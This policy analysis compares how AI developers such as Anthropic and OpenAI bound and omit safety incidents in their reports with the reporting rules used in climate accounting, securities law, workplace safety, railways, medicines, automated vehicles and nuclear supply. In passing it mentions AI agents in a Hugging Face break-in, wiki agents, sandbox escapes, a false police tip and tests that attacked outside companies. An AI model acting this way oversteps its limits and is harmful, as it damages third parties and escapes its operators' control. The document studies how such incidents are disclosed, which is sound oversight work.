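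The number of incidents counted also depends on the stage of the investigation. A first automated scan produces leads, most of which turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's September scan flagged millions of transcripts, but a review of them found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Tens of thousands of cases under investigation could likewise include only a few dozen serious ones. A plaintiff, however, has reason to count every event that might breach a duty, particularly where a court can impose a penalty for each violation.

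The smallest number is not necessarily correct. OpenAI chose what to include in its six reports, and Wikimedia's account came out only afterwards. To make the figures comparable, OpenAI would have to publish how many leads it had, examined and confirmed, and its rule for grouping actions into incidents.

### When an exclusion misleads

Even when a developer has a good reason for leaving something out, whether the report is misleading depends mostly on what readers are likely to believe afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report stated in its introduction that it excluded dangers in which people's deliberate harmful acts play a central role, so nobody who read the introduction would have taken the report as a judgement on terrorism. Anthropic described its February 2026 risk report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, which gave readers reason to think, wrongly, that it covered contractors'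 platforms. Anthropic appears to have acted in good faith, but this broad claim made the omission more misleading than it would have been in a report with a narrower stated scope.

The wiki case is worse in one respect, because some people at OpenAI apparently knew about the agents while the public did not. No document claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was the only case of its kind, but OpenAI was publishing accounts of it and answering politicians' questions, so readers would naturally have assumed that the company would mention similar behaviour elsewhere.

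Developers have two fair objections to listing everything they leave out. They can't list operations they have forgotten or incidents they haven't found, and a detailed list of redactions might help an attacker find a weakness. Developers can address the first objection by describing their search, including its dates, the models and types of operation it covered, and the behaviour it looked for. Readers can then see, for example, that a search for sandbox escapes would miss a false tip to the police. Developers can address the second by keeping descriptions general. "One incident during internal use, withheld because the flaw hasn't been fixed" would help readers considerably without giving an attacker much to use.

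Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports, but he wrote on thezvi that the August one moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic did disclose that an incident was missing, by publishing Mythos 5's criticism of the omission. But readers learned only that the incident was the most informative one, not whether it was also the worst.

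## How do financial and climate reporting rules set their boundaries?

Companies have long had to decide which subsidiaries, joint ventures and suppliers to include in their financial accounts, and they now make similar decisions about greenhouse gas emissions and cybersecurity breaches. Rule-makers in these fields also have to stop companies from improving their figures by moving activities outside the reporting boundary. An AI developer might do the same by giving risky work to an affiliate or a contractor.

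### Three ways to count a joint venture

Thousands of organisations report their emissions under the standards of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership between an environmental research institute and a business council. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to follow these standards, so it very probably applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

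The current edition of the Protocol's Corporate Standard, which the business council WBCSD keeps in its archive, dates from 2004. A company begins by setting its organisational boundary, and can choose from three approaches:

- **Equity share.** The company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. If it owns 60 percent of a factory, it counts 60 percent of the factory's emissions.
- **Financial control.** The company counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies in order to benefit economically. If partners share that control, each counts its own share.
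- **Operational control.** The company counts all the emissions of an operation if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there.

A company can own most of a business without controlling it. In the standard's example, a fictional chemicals group owns 56 percent of a company called Nallo, which sets its own policies. The group counts 56 percent of Nallo's emissions under the equity share method and none under the financial or operational control methods. It owns 43 percent of another company, QuickFix, but has both financial and operational control, so it counts 43 percent of QuickFix's emissions under equity share and all of them under either control method.

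In the standard's examples, BP used equity share, which included sites that other companies ran. Royal Dutch/Shell used operational control, partly because a minority partner with a veto could stop it from running a venture it mostly owned.

### The same approaches applied to incidents

Suppose an AI developer had to count safety incidents by these rules. The developer wholly owns and runs laboratory A. It owns 60 percent of B and controls B's finances, but a partner runs B. It owns 40 percent of C and runs C, but C's majority owner controls C's finances. It also hires an external evaluator, E.

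| Operation | Actual incidents | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **34** | **30** | **40** |

The developer could truthfully report 30, 34 or 40 incidents. None of these totals includes the five at E, which the developer neither owns nor controls.

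If the partners choose different approaches, some incidents can go uncounted and others can be counted twice. If the developer uses financial control and C's majority owner uses operational control, neither would count C's 30 incidents. If B's operator also used operational control, it and the developer would both count B's 20. WBCSD accepts that double counting may not matter in voluntary public reports, as long as each company discloses its approach. Double counting does matter in emissions trading, where companies pay for each tonne.

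Equity share avoids both problems if every owner uses it. The developer would report 34 incidents and its partners 26, which add up to the 60 that happened at A, B and C. This works well for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it, and two owners can sensibly divide responsibility for it.

But officials have to investigate a break-in as a whole, even if the developer owns only 60 percent of the operation. If the developer counts B's 20 incidents as 12, officials can't match that number to particular dates or victims. Incidents also differ so much in severity that a total of 34 may be less worrying than a total of three. A developer that owns part of an operation should therefore describe each incident there in full. If its partner reports the same incident, officials can match the two accounts, which they couldn't do with two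 reports of the same tonne of emissions.

Some of WBCSD's reasons for choosing between the approaches also apply to AI. Ownership and financial control better show who may eventually have to pay for damage. Governments usually prefer operational control because the operator is normally responsible for complying with the law. A company can also get better data from a site it runs. Likewise, an AI developer that runs a laboratory has the logs and can stop an experiment.

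WBCSD warns that a company using operational control may struggle to show that its report is complete, because there is unlikely to be a matching list of assets to check it against. Under financial control, a reader can start with the subsidiaries in the company's accounts. Anthropic's February risk report was similarly hard to check. It omitted the contractors' platforms, and reviewers had no list of operations that would have revealed the gap.

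### Emissions elsewhere in the value chain

After choosing which operations to include, a company sorts its emissions into the Protocol's three "scopes". Scope 1 contains direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 contains emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 contains other emissions that result from its activities but come from sources it doesn't own or control, such as a supplier's factory or a customer's use of its products. Scope 3 has 15 categories, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business.

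Scope 3 lets a company disclose a supplier's emissions without claiming to run the supplier. In the AI example, the five incidents at E would appear there, and incidents at C could too if the developer used financial control. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* explains that a company leaves a joint venture outside its financial control out of scopes 1 and 2, but considers its share of the venture's emissions under investments, the fifteenth category of scope 3. The developer would then report 30 incidents of its own and 17 under scope 3, 12 from C and five from E. The other 18 at C would still be missing, because the investments category is also based on ownership.

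A separate category is useful because the developer knows less about E than about A. Mixing the two would make the main total less reliable, while leaving E out would hide five incidents involving the developer's models. The same emission can appear in several companies' scope 3 figures, so adding those figures together would count it more than once. Double counting is less of a problem for incidents, provided each entry identifies the event.

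Value-chain reporting can also expand without an obvious limit, because each supplier has suppliers of its own. The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues that the current scope 3 boundary provides neither a clear standard of completeness nor totals that are comparable between companies in the same industry, and it recommends a narrower boundary. A safety disclosure has a more natural limit, since it could cover only suppliers and partners that run, test or help train the developer's models. That would exclude an office cleaning company, for example.

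### The revision of the standard

The GHG Protocol is revising all of these rules. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) describes a draft that would abolish the equity share approach. In 2023, only 2 percent of companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP, a large environmental database, used that approach. The draft recommends the financial control approach, in which emissions reporting covers the same list of companies as the financial accounts. If that would give an incomplete picture, the company should separately report emissions from anything else it operates.

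The developer in the example would then report the 30 incidents from A and B in its main total and C's 30 alongside it. If it also included E as part of its value chain, it would report all 65. This approach suits incidents better than any of the older ones because every event appears in full and the reader can see why the developer is reporting it.

The draft would also let a company use operational control alone if it explained why. The explanation should include a comparison of what the company controls financially and what it controls operationally, so that readers could see which operations the choice left out.

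The draft would also change the definition of operational control. The 2004 test requires "full authority", so it can leave out an activity that two companies run together, since neither has full authority over it. Under the draft, a company has operational control if it has the "power or practical ability" to direct or carry out the activity, whoever legally owns it. When several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power counts as the operator. Under such a test, Irregular and Anthropic could argue about which had more power over the tests that went wrong, but they could not both avoid reporting on the grounds that neither had full authority.

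None of this is final. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization and hold a public consultation, planned for the second quarter of 2027. The trade site OneStop ESG reports that publication is due in late 2028. Until then, companies can keep using all three approaches.

### Breaches of systems "owned or used"

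US securities law is a closer comparison in one respect, because it deals with incidents rather than quantities. A company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it was material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay, so it can't postpone disclosure indefinitely by not deciding.

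According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, the rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" that endangers those systems or their information. A registrant is a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule's definition of information systems covers electronic resources "owned or used by" the company.

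The word "used" extends the rule to suppliers' systems. If hackers steal customer records that a company keeps on a cloud provider's computers, the theft happened on a system the company used. The company may have to disclose it even though it holds no shares in the provider and can't direct the provider's staff. The provider doesn't become an affiliate, and the company has to consider only incidents on the systems it uses and disclose those that are material to its own investors.

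The SEC refused companies' request for protection from liability for what they disclosed about other firms' systems, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. A company must disclose the information available to it, but generally doesn't have to seek more outside its normal channels with the supplier. This makes the duty manageable, though a company with a weak supplier contract may learn very little.

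Another article on JD Supra points out that an incident on a supplier's system may require disclosure by the supplier, the customer, both or neither. The hack of the recruitment firm Mercor shows how neither could be required to disclose. If Meta's data was on Mercor's systems, Meta might have had to disclose the theft, but only if the theft was material to a company of Meta's size. A private vendor has no duty to file with the SEC. A breach could therefore matter a great deal to AI safety without anyone having to tell investors about it.

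An AI law could borrow the "owned or used" test without adopting the investor's point of view. If a developer used a labelling vendor's platform or an evaluator's computers to train or test its models, it would then have to report dangerous events on those systems. The test works less well for customers and volunteers. When a hobbyist runs downloaded weights at home, the developer isn't using the hobbyist's computer. To cover that case, legislators would need to base the reporting duty on whose model was involved, as SB 53 does.

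The second half of the SEC's definition would also need to change. If an AI agent used its developer's network to attack a third party, the attack would meet that part of the definition only if it also endangered the developer's own systems or information. For AI incidents, danger to the third party's systems matters at least as much.

#### Grouping and updating

The SEC's definition includes a series of related intrusions, so a company can't avoid disclosure by treating one large attack as many small ones. In the final rule, SEC (2023) gave the example of one attacker making several smaller attacks that are material only when combined. Several attackers exploiting the same flaw can also count as a series. After companies objected that they would have to track every minor event, the SEC dropped a broader proposal to add up all immaterial incidents.

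Grouping makes small breaches reportable under the SEC's rule. Irregular used it for the opposite purpose, to reduce the number of incidents counted, when it argued that its customers' cases were not materially separate. A safety rule could require developers to group related events when deciding whether they are serious enough to report, but still list each event in the report.

The rule also covers facts that a company doesn't know yet. In its first filing, the company must identify any required information that is missing. It must determine that information without unreasonable delay and amend the filing within four business days of determining it or of its becoming available. California's SB 53 allows an AI developer to amend its report but doesn't require it to. The SEC also reminds companies that they may have a duty to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it, for example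 after finding evidence that already existed at the time. A similar duty would suit an AI developer that learns its search of transcripts missed an incident.

Companies must also describe their cybersecurity processes in their annual reports, including whether they have any for overseeing risks from outside service providers, but they don't have to name the providers. One commenter on the proposal wanted names so that investors could see whether breaches kept happening at the same firms. Others asked for only general information about suppliers, and the SEC cut some of the detail it had proposed. A confidential report to a regulator could include the names without showing attackers which providers to target.

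These rules may not last. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists responses to a petition to rescind the four-day disclosure requirement. In November 2026, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) described what appeared to be a line-by-line review of the regulation that contains the annual requirements. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Moves to Scrap Biden-Era Rule on Climate Risk Disclosures* (2026) reports that the SEC has proposed to rescind its separate climate disclosure rules, which never took effect.

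### The EU's sustainability reports

Under the EU's European Sustainability Reporting Standards, a parent company must report on the same group as in its consolidated financial accounts, including its subsidiaries. It must also report important information about its value chain, including suppliers and customers. A supplier's problem belongs in the report because of its connection to the company's business, even if the company owns no part of the supplier.

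It has been harder to decide how to treat sites that a company runs but doesn't control financially. The 2023 climate standard called for separate emissions figures for the consolidated group and for other operations under the company's operational control. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, sent the European Commission a simplified version in December 2025. This version bases the main figures on financial control and reserves operational control for additional figures where the main ones would not fairly present the company's emissions. The Protocol's draft is very similar.

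In early 2026, the EU also adopted changes narrowing the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Smaller suppliers can refuse to give their customers more information than a voluntary reporting standard calls for.

A company often can't get the data it wants from suppliers. The original standards required it to make reasonable efforts to get the data and then to estimate what was missing, for example from industry averages. EFRAG's simplified version removes the preference for data directly from suppliers and limits the search to information available without undue cost or effort. During a company's first three years of reporting, EU law also requires it to explain what it did to obtain any missing value-chain information, why it didn't succeed and how it plans to get the information in future.

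Estimates are reasonable for emissions because two steel mills of the same type probably emit similar amounts per tonne of steel, but estimates of incidents are nearly useless. A developer can't learn from an industry average whether an evaluator's test broke into a real company last month. The required explanation would be much more useful. A developer could write that it asked 12 vendors about unauthorised use of its models, that nine replied, and that the other three will have to answer under their next contracts. Readers would then know that the absence of reported incidents at those three vendors is very weak evidence that none occurred.

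The protection for smaller suppliers would be harder to justify in AI safety. Many external evaluators have far fewer than 1,000 employees, so a similar limit could exempt the organisations most likely to know about an accident. Telling a developer that a test led to an attack on an outsider also takes much less work than measuring emissions from every delivery van.

### Lower figures without fewer emissions

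A company can reduce its reported emissions by changing who owns or runs an asset. At a July 2026 meeting of the experts revising the GHG Protocol, one member warned that companies might lower their scope 1 and 2 figures by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing the underlying emissions. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) records that staff acknowledged this as a disadvantage of basing the reporting boundary on the balance sheet. Other members worried that short-term leases, which accounting rules can keep off the balance sheet, would move significant emissions into scope 3, where they may receive less scrutiny.

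These warnings, from people who prepare, check and use emissions reports, don't show how often companies choose a boundary for this reason. A company may lease a building simply because leasing is cheaper. The experts also disagreed about the remedy. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 wanted to go by who had the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the answer to depend on the company's chosen approach, and 8 abstained.

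Under operational control, a developer can lower its reported total by handing operations to a partner. If the developer in the earlier example let its partner run C, its total would fall from 40 incidents to 10, even if C had just as many accidents afterwards. AI developers also rent a lot of computing power, so a safety rule based on the balance sheet could include an accident on a machine the developer owned but leave out the same accident on a rented one.

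#### One consistent method

The simplest protection is to make a company choose one approach and keep to it. WBCSD requires every level of a corporate group to use the parent's choice, so a parent can't count one joint venture by ownership and another by operational control to get the lowest total. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tells organisations to apply their chosen approach consistently. This stops a company from picking a different rule for each site, but it can still choose whichever rule gives the lowest total for the whole group. The draft's comparison of financial and operational control would help to expose such a choice.

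#### Restating earlier figures

Even under consistent rules, a firm that sells its dirtiest factory will report lower emissions without any improvement in how it operates. The Protocol therefore makes companies recalculate the emissions of their base year, the earlier year they use for comparison, after significant changes of this kind. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August, the Protocol's staff explain that the purpose is to make changes in the figures reflect actual changes in emissions, not changes in what the boundary includes.

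The experts considered explicitly extending base-year recalculation to outsourcing. In a poll of 36 members, 19 wanted to require companies to recalculate base-year emissions when activities move between the three scopes, and 11 wanted only to recommend it. A company that hired a contractor to run its delivery vans would then move the vans' base-year emissions into scope 3, so the change would no longer look like a cut in emissions. Most members also supported recommending that companies recalculate when a change affects at least 5 percent of a scope's emissions, though one noted that a smaller error could still determine whether a company had met its target.

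Old data may not exist for an activity that the company has just outsourced or acquired. Under the draft, the company should preferably estimate the missing data, for example by working backward from recent years. It could instead choose a new base year or, as a last resort, acknowledge that it hasn't recalculated. Some members worried about the cost, and one noted that restating figures after selling a site removes the credit for any emissions cuts the company made there.

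Anthropic did something similar when it raised its assessment of the February risk after discovering that it had left out its contractors' platforms. If it had changed only the August rating, a reader comparing the two reports could have concluded that the risk had risen over those six months, even though much of it already existed in February.

Restating an incident record needs more care than restating emissions. A developer that sold laboratory C could subtract C's 30 incidents from earlier years' totals to make them comparable with later ones, but those incidents still happened while the developer was running C. It should keep the original list and publish the adjusted totals beside it.

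#### Exclusions with reasons

The Protocol's current standard also requires companies to disclose and justify any sources, facilities or operations they leave out, but it sets no numerical limit on these exclusions. The 2025 draft would let a company exclude at most 1 percent of its scope 1 emissions, 1 percent of its scope 2 emissions and 5 percent of the scope 3 emissions it must report. The company would have to estimate its total emissions to show that it was within these limits.

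Although a company has to estimate every source, the Protocol does not require it to report them all. The Protocol explains that, under such a requirement, an auditor could fail a company over any unreported source, however small. The limits let companies leave poor estimates of minor sources out of their public figures, as long as they explain the exclusion.

A percentage limit would be dangerous for incidents because the 1 percent that a developer left out could include the worst case. A developer also cannot calculate what share of its incidents it has missed if it never searched for them. The requirement to name an excluded operation and give a reason would work much better. Anthropic could have followed it in August by stating which internal models it had not assessed and why. However, a developer cannot name an operation it has overlooked.

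## How do accident and product-safety rules treat contractors and volunteers?

Financial and climate rules mostly set their scope by ownership and control. Rules on accidents and dangerous products more often depend on who directed the work, whose product was involved, or who heard about the harm. Factories, railways and drug trials have long relied on people not on the main company's payroll, so regulators have had to decide who must report, whose injuries or failures count, when a company "knows" about an event, and how to avoid counting the same event twice.

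### Workplaces: who supervises the worker

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most US employers with more than ten employees to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. The log covers everyone on the payroll. Under 29 CFR 1904.31, quoted in National Law Review, it also covers people on another company's payroll if the employer supervises them "on a day-to-day basis". According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an employer does this when it specifies the result of the work and also controls the details and methods.

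Suppose a staffing agency sends a worker to a warehouse, whose foreman decides which pallets the worker moves, with which truck and in what order. If the worker breaks a wrist, the warehouse records the injury, even though the agency pays the wages. Now suppose the warehouse hires an electrical firm to rewire a wall and specifies only the result. The electricians follow their own foreman, so the electrical firm records any injury to its staff.

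According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, a company that supervises workers day to day must record their injuries even if it calls them independent contractors. But the rules protect only employees, so the injury log normally leaves out unpaid volunteers and people who are truly self-employed.

An employer must record an injury within seven calendar days of receiving information about it. It must report a death to OSHA within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. If it learns of the event late, the reporting period starts when someone tells the employer or any of its agents, so a manager can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from head office.

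OSHA wants each injury recorded in only one log and expects the employers involved to coordinate. When a staffing agency and its client share supervision, OSHA (2015) says that whichever one supervises the worker day to day should record the injury. OSHA also says the agency need not record an injury to a worker whom another employer supervises, even if that employer is exempt from keeping records, so an injury at a very small firm may not appear in any log.

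### Railways: what the person was doing

US railroads must report accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) under 49 CFR Part 225, even when the injured person works for a contractor or has no employer. The railroad assigns each injured person to a class, which can depend on what the person was doing at the time. For example, the *FRA Guide for Preparing Accident/Incident Reports* (2019) puts an employee hurt in railroad living quarters in Class B, for employees not on duty, unless the employee was working. Four other classes cover contractors and volunteers.

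| Class | Who belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F: Worker on duty, contractor | A contractor's worker who operates on-track equipment or does other safety-sensitive work | A welder repairing track |
| G: Contractor, other | A contractor's worker doing anything else | An office cleaner |
| H: Worker on duty, volunteer | An unpaid person who operates on-track equipment or does other safety-sensitive work | A volunteer driving a heritage train |
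| I: Volunteer, other | An unpaid person helping the railroad in another way | A volunteer in the gift shop |

Safety-sensitive work includes dispatching trains and inspecting or repairing track, signals and rolling stock. A volunteer who drives a train badly can cause the same collision as a paid driver, so it makes sense to classify volunteers by their work. Other railway rules take the same approach. When a railroad blames an accident on an employee's error, it must fill in an extra form about that person's role, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2009) counted on-duty contractors and volunteers as employees for this purpose. The railway alcohol and drug rules (eCFR) also define employees to include volunteers.

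Railroads must report a wider range of injuries and illnesses for their own employees than for contractors' employees. A railroad must report anyone's death, and any injury that requires medical treatment. For its own employees, it must also report injuries that lead to a day off work, restricted duties or loss of consciousness, and certain occupational illnesses. The Federal Railroad Administration set out separate criteria for contractors' employees in a 2003 rule. If a contractor's track worker strains a muscle and rests for two days without medical treatment, the railroad need not report it. A railroad may never see a contractor's medical records, which is a practical reason to treat illnesses differently, but it would usually know that a worker had missed a shift.

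Small heritage lines have a further exemption. If a railway has no connection to the national network, it need not report injuries that don't involve a train or other equipment in service on the track. It would have to report an injury to a volunteer hit by a moving carriage, but not to one who fell off a ladder while painting a shed.

Part 225 has traditionally given railroads seven working days to log a case after receiving information about it. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) proposed changing this to 15 calendar days, and its 2026 final rule, *Miscellaneous Amendments to FRA's Accident Reporting Regulations*, gives railroads more time to complete certain forms. Railroads must also have a written plan to ensure that any department that hears about accidents, such as the medical office, tells the department that reports them.

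When two railroads share a line, each must report injuries to its own employees and to other people on its own train, according to Chan Robles' copy of the regulation, *§ 225.23 Joint operations*. This produces one report for each injured person. But if their trains collide, both railroads must report the collision, as must the railroad that maintains the track if it is a third company, according to FindLaw's copy, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.225.23 Joint operations* (2025). The form includes the other railroad's name and accident number, so the FRA can match the reports and compare the accounts without counting the collision twice.

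### Medicines: what the company hears

A drug company's duty to report harm depends mainly on what it learns, because it can't supervise everyone who takes its medicine. Under the US rule for approved drugs, 21 CFR 314.80, the company that holds the approval must review reports of harm from any source, including customers, scientific articles and studies it did not run. It must report any event that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of receiving the information. If the event occurred in a study, the company must send this rapid report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

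Packers and distributors named on the label have reporting duties too, but they can send serious cases to the approval holder within five calendar days instead of reporting to the FDA. This avoids duplicate reports and gives the case to the company that knows the drug best, but it can add delay. If a distributor hears of a case on 1 March and passes it on five days later, the approval holder has until 21 March to report it.

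#### Trials and contractors

In a clinical trial, the doctor running a trial site must immediately tell the sponsor, the company or person responsible for the trial, about nearly all serious adverse events, even if the drug doesn't seem to be the cause. The sponsor reviews evidence from all the sites and decides what to report to the FDA. It must report most serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days of deciding that they qualify, and fatal or life-threatening ones within seven days of first receiving the information. It must also warn the other doctors testing the drug. A doctor who organises an independent study of an experimental use is normally its sponsor, and so has the sponsor's duties.

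Sponsors of clinical trials often hire contract research organisations to run them. A sponsor can transfer its duties to such a firm, which then faces the same penalties as a sponsor for failing to carry them out. But the transfer must be in writing, and any duty the document doesn't mention stays with the sponsor.

#### The international guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups, has a guideline called E2D on reporting harm from approved medicines. The revised version took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the guideline's main deadline for urgent cases as 15 calendar days after "day zero".

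Under EU guidance, a contractor's delay does not extend a company's deadline for reporting a suspected reaction to a medicine. The deadline is counted from "day zero", the day any of the company's personnel, including contractors and sales representatives, has four facts: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If a contractor's call centre receives these facts on 1 March and waits five days to pass them on, the deadline is still 16 March.

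The guideline also distinguishes spontaneous reports, such as an unprompted email from a patient, from solicited ones, which come from organised projects such as trials and patient support programmes. Companies assess whether the medicine could have caused the event described in a solicited report, but they normally assume that the sender of a spontaneous report suspected the medicine. Without that assumption, a company could set aside thousands of complaints because no patient had proved the cause.

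According to RAPS, social media and market research have become more important sources of safety information since the first version of ICH's guideline in 2003. ICH expects companies to check the websites and other digital platforms they run, but not to search the whole internet. If a company learns of a case on someone else's platform, it should still assess whether to report it. Some companies objected even to this, and one comment collected by the European Medicines Agency on the draft revision called it unrealistic to follow up cases on platforms outside a company's responsibility. For example, a company may have no way to contact an anonymous person who complained of chest pains in a forum.

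Several companies may still report the same patient. ICH's reporting format gives each case a unique number that later reports should keep, and regulators search their databases for duplicates. Companies can also agree by contract that one of them will report cases found in scientific journals, but the company that holds the approval remains responsible.

### Automated vehicles: the 2025 crash order

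The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but need a human driver to pay attention throughout.

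NHTSA's order defines a reporting entity as any company on an attached list, which named 106 companies in 2026. They include makers of vehicles, equipment or software, and operators of fully automated vehicles. Unlisted companies and individual car owners have no duty under the order. The list makes it easy to tell who must report, but NHTSA has to keep adding new firms.

The order covers a crash if the company made the vehicle or its automated system, or operated the automated vehicle. The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A manufacturer must therefore report a customer's crash that meets the other conditions, even though it neither employs nor supervises the driver. A robotaxi company would likewise have to report such a crash if a contractor had supplied the safety driver.

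#### When a company has notice

NHTSA defines notice as information received "from any internal or external source and in any form", including vehicle data, customer complaints, news reports and lawsuits. An allegation that describes a reportable crash counts as notice even if the company hasn't verified it.

A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report many less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, but they need not report near misses.

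In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted independent checks of companies' reports. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that this would delay important information, and that it can investigate further when necessary. But early reports can be badly incomplete. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked the person into its path. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

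Even under a broad definition of notice, some companies are better informed than others. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will hear about more crashes than one that waits for complaints, so its record may look worse. NHTSA warns that its data aren't meant for direct comparisons between technologies, partly because it doesn't collect total mileage.

#### One crash, several companies

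Suppose one company builds a car, another supplies its driving software and a third operates it as a robotaxi. Earlier versions of the order could have required all three to report the same crash. Since 2025, one report has been enough, unless another company has materially different information. If the robotaxi operator reports that the car hit a cyclist, the software company must still file its own report if its records show that the system failed to detect the bicycle.

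Each company remains responsible for either reporting or making sure that another company has reported. This avoids a weakness of a simple single-reporter rule, under which each company could assume that another had filed.

NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. This and the other changes helped cut the estimated yearly reporting burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208. But when a company files nothing, the regulator now has to infer that it had no crashes, which the company previously had to state.

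### The driving that California left out

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements, meaning cases where a safety driver took over or the automated mode switched off because of a failure or safety concern. These reports became a popular measure of progress, but they left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulations, and systems below Level 3, the lowest level at which the car can do all the driving in some conditions. The rules also excluded driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers.

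The last exclusion covered more driving as the technology succeeded. Companies with testing permits drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers on board. Much of that driving would have been outside the disengagement reports. Waymo's move from testing to a commercial service therefore removed many of its failures from the reports as more of the public began to use its cars.

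The reporting gap was smaller for crashes. California did not require crash reports for deployed vehicles, but the Assembly paper says that companies sent them anyway, and the federal order applied regardless of the state permit. The DMV knew less about vehicles that stopped in traffic and couldn't continue, as Waymo cars did when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025. It learned of these cases only from social media and the news.

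California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles and total mileage under both testing and deployment permits, but hard braking only during testing. Companies must also report crashes in the federal format, even if the federal requirement ends.

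The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little meaningful information about safety. A cautious company could look worse than a reckless one because its drivers took over sooner. The new measures should be harder to distort in this way, though a company can still influence the number of system failures it reports by how it classifies malfunctions.

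### Nuclear supply: duties on the supplier

A company that supplies safety valves to a US nuclear plant has its own duty under 10 CFR Part 21 to report dangerous defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Part 21 also applies to companies that build, own or operate plants. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so the details of Part 21 may change.

Part 21 covers "basic components", such as parts needed to shut down a reactor safely. It also covers related services, including design, inspection, testing and consulting. A laboratory that wrongly certifies a valve can therefore have reporting duties even though it didn't make the valve.

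Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial goods. If a plant buys bolts made for general sale, the duty falls on the company that checks them and accepts them for safety-related use, not on the factory that made them. Buyers of basic components must state in their purchase documents that Part 21 applies, so suppliers know about their duty from the start.

Unlike California's SB 53, Part 21 defines discovery. A company discovers a problem when it completes the document that first identifies it. It then normally has 60 days to work out whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard, or to send the NRC an interim report. If it finds a reportable defect, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person has two days to notify the NRC. Directors and officers who knowingly fail to do so can face civil penalties themselves. The weak point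 is that a company that is slow to document a problem also delays its deadline.

A supplier often can't tell how serious a fault is, because it may not know where a plant has installed the part. It must then tell its customers within five working days of realising that it can't judge the fault, so that they can evaluate it. To avoid duplicate reports, a company need not notify the NRC if its responsible officer actually knows that the NRC has already received written notice of the defect, but the officer can't just assume that the plant operator has reported it.

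### How contracted work goes unreported

Companies don't always report injuries, even when the law clearly requires it. In 2011, a review by Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that over five years, Network Rail, which runs most of the country's rail infrastructure, and its contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 injuries that they were legally required to report. The review found that staff and contractors felt pressure, and in some cases fear, when they had accidents. The estimate includes Network Rail's own staff, so it doesn't show how much contracting out contributed, but a contractor that may lose its next job has an obvious reason to underreport accidents.

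Companies can also overlook safety reports from activities they don't treat as sources of safety information. In 2012, European regulators announced that the drug company Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme it sponsored. The reports included 15,161 deaths, many of which may have resulted from the patients' illnesses. A later European review found that these reports did not change the medicines' overall balance of benefits and risks. Roche had the information, much as Anthropic had the transcripts from its contractors' platforms, but had not recognised that its safety staff needed to check the programme.

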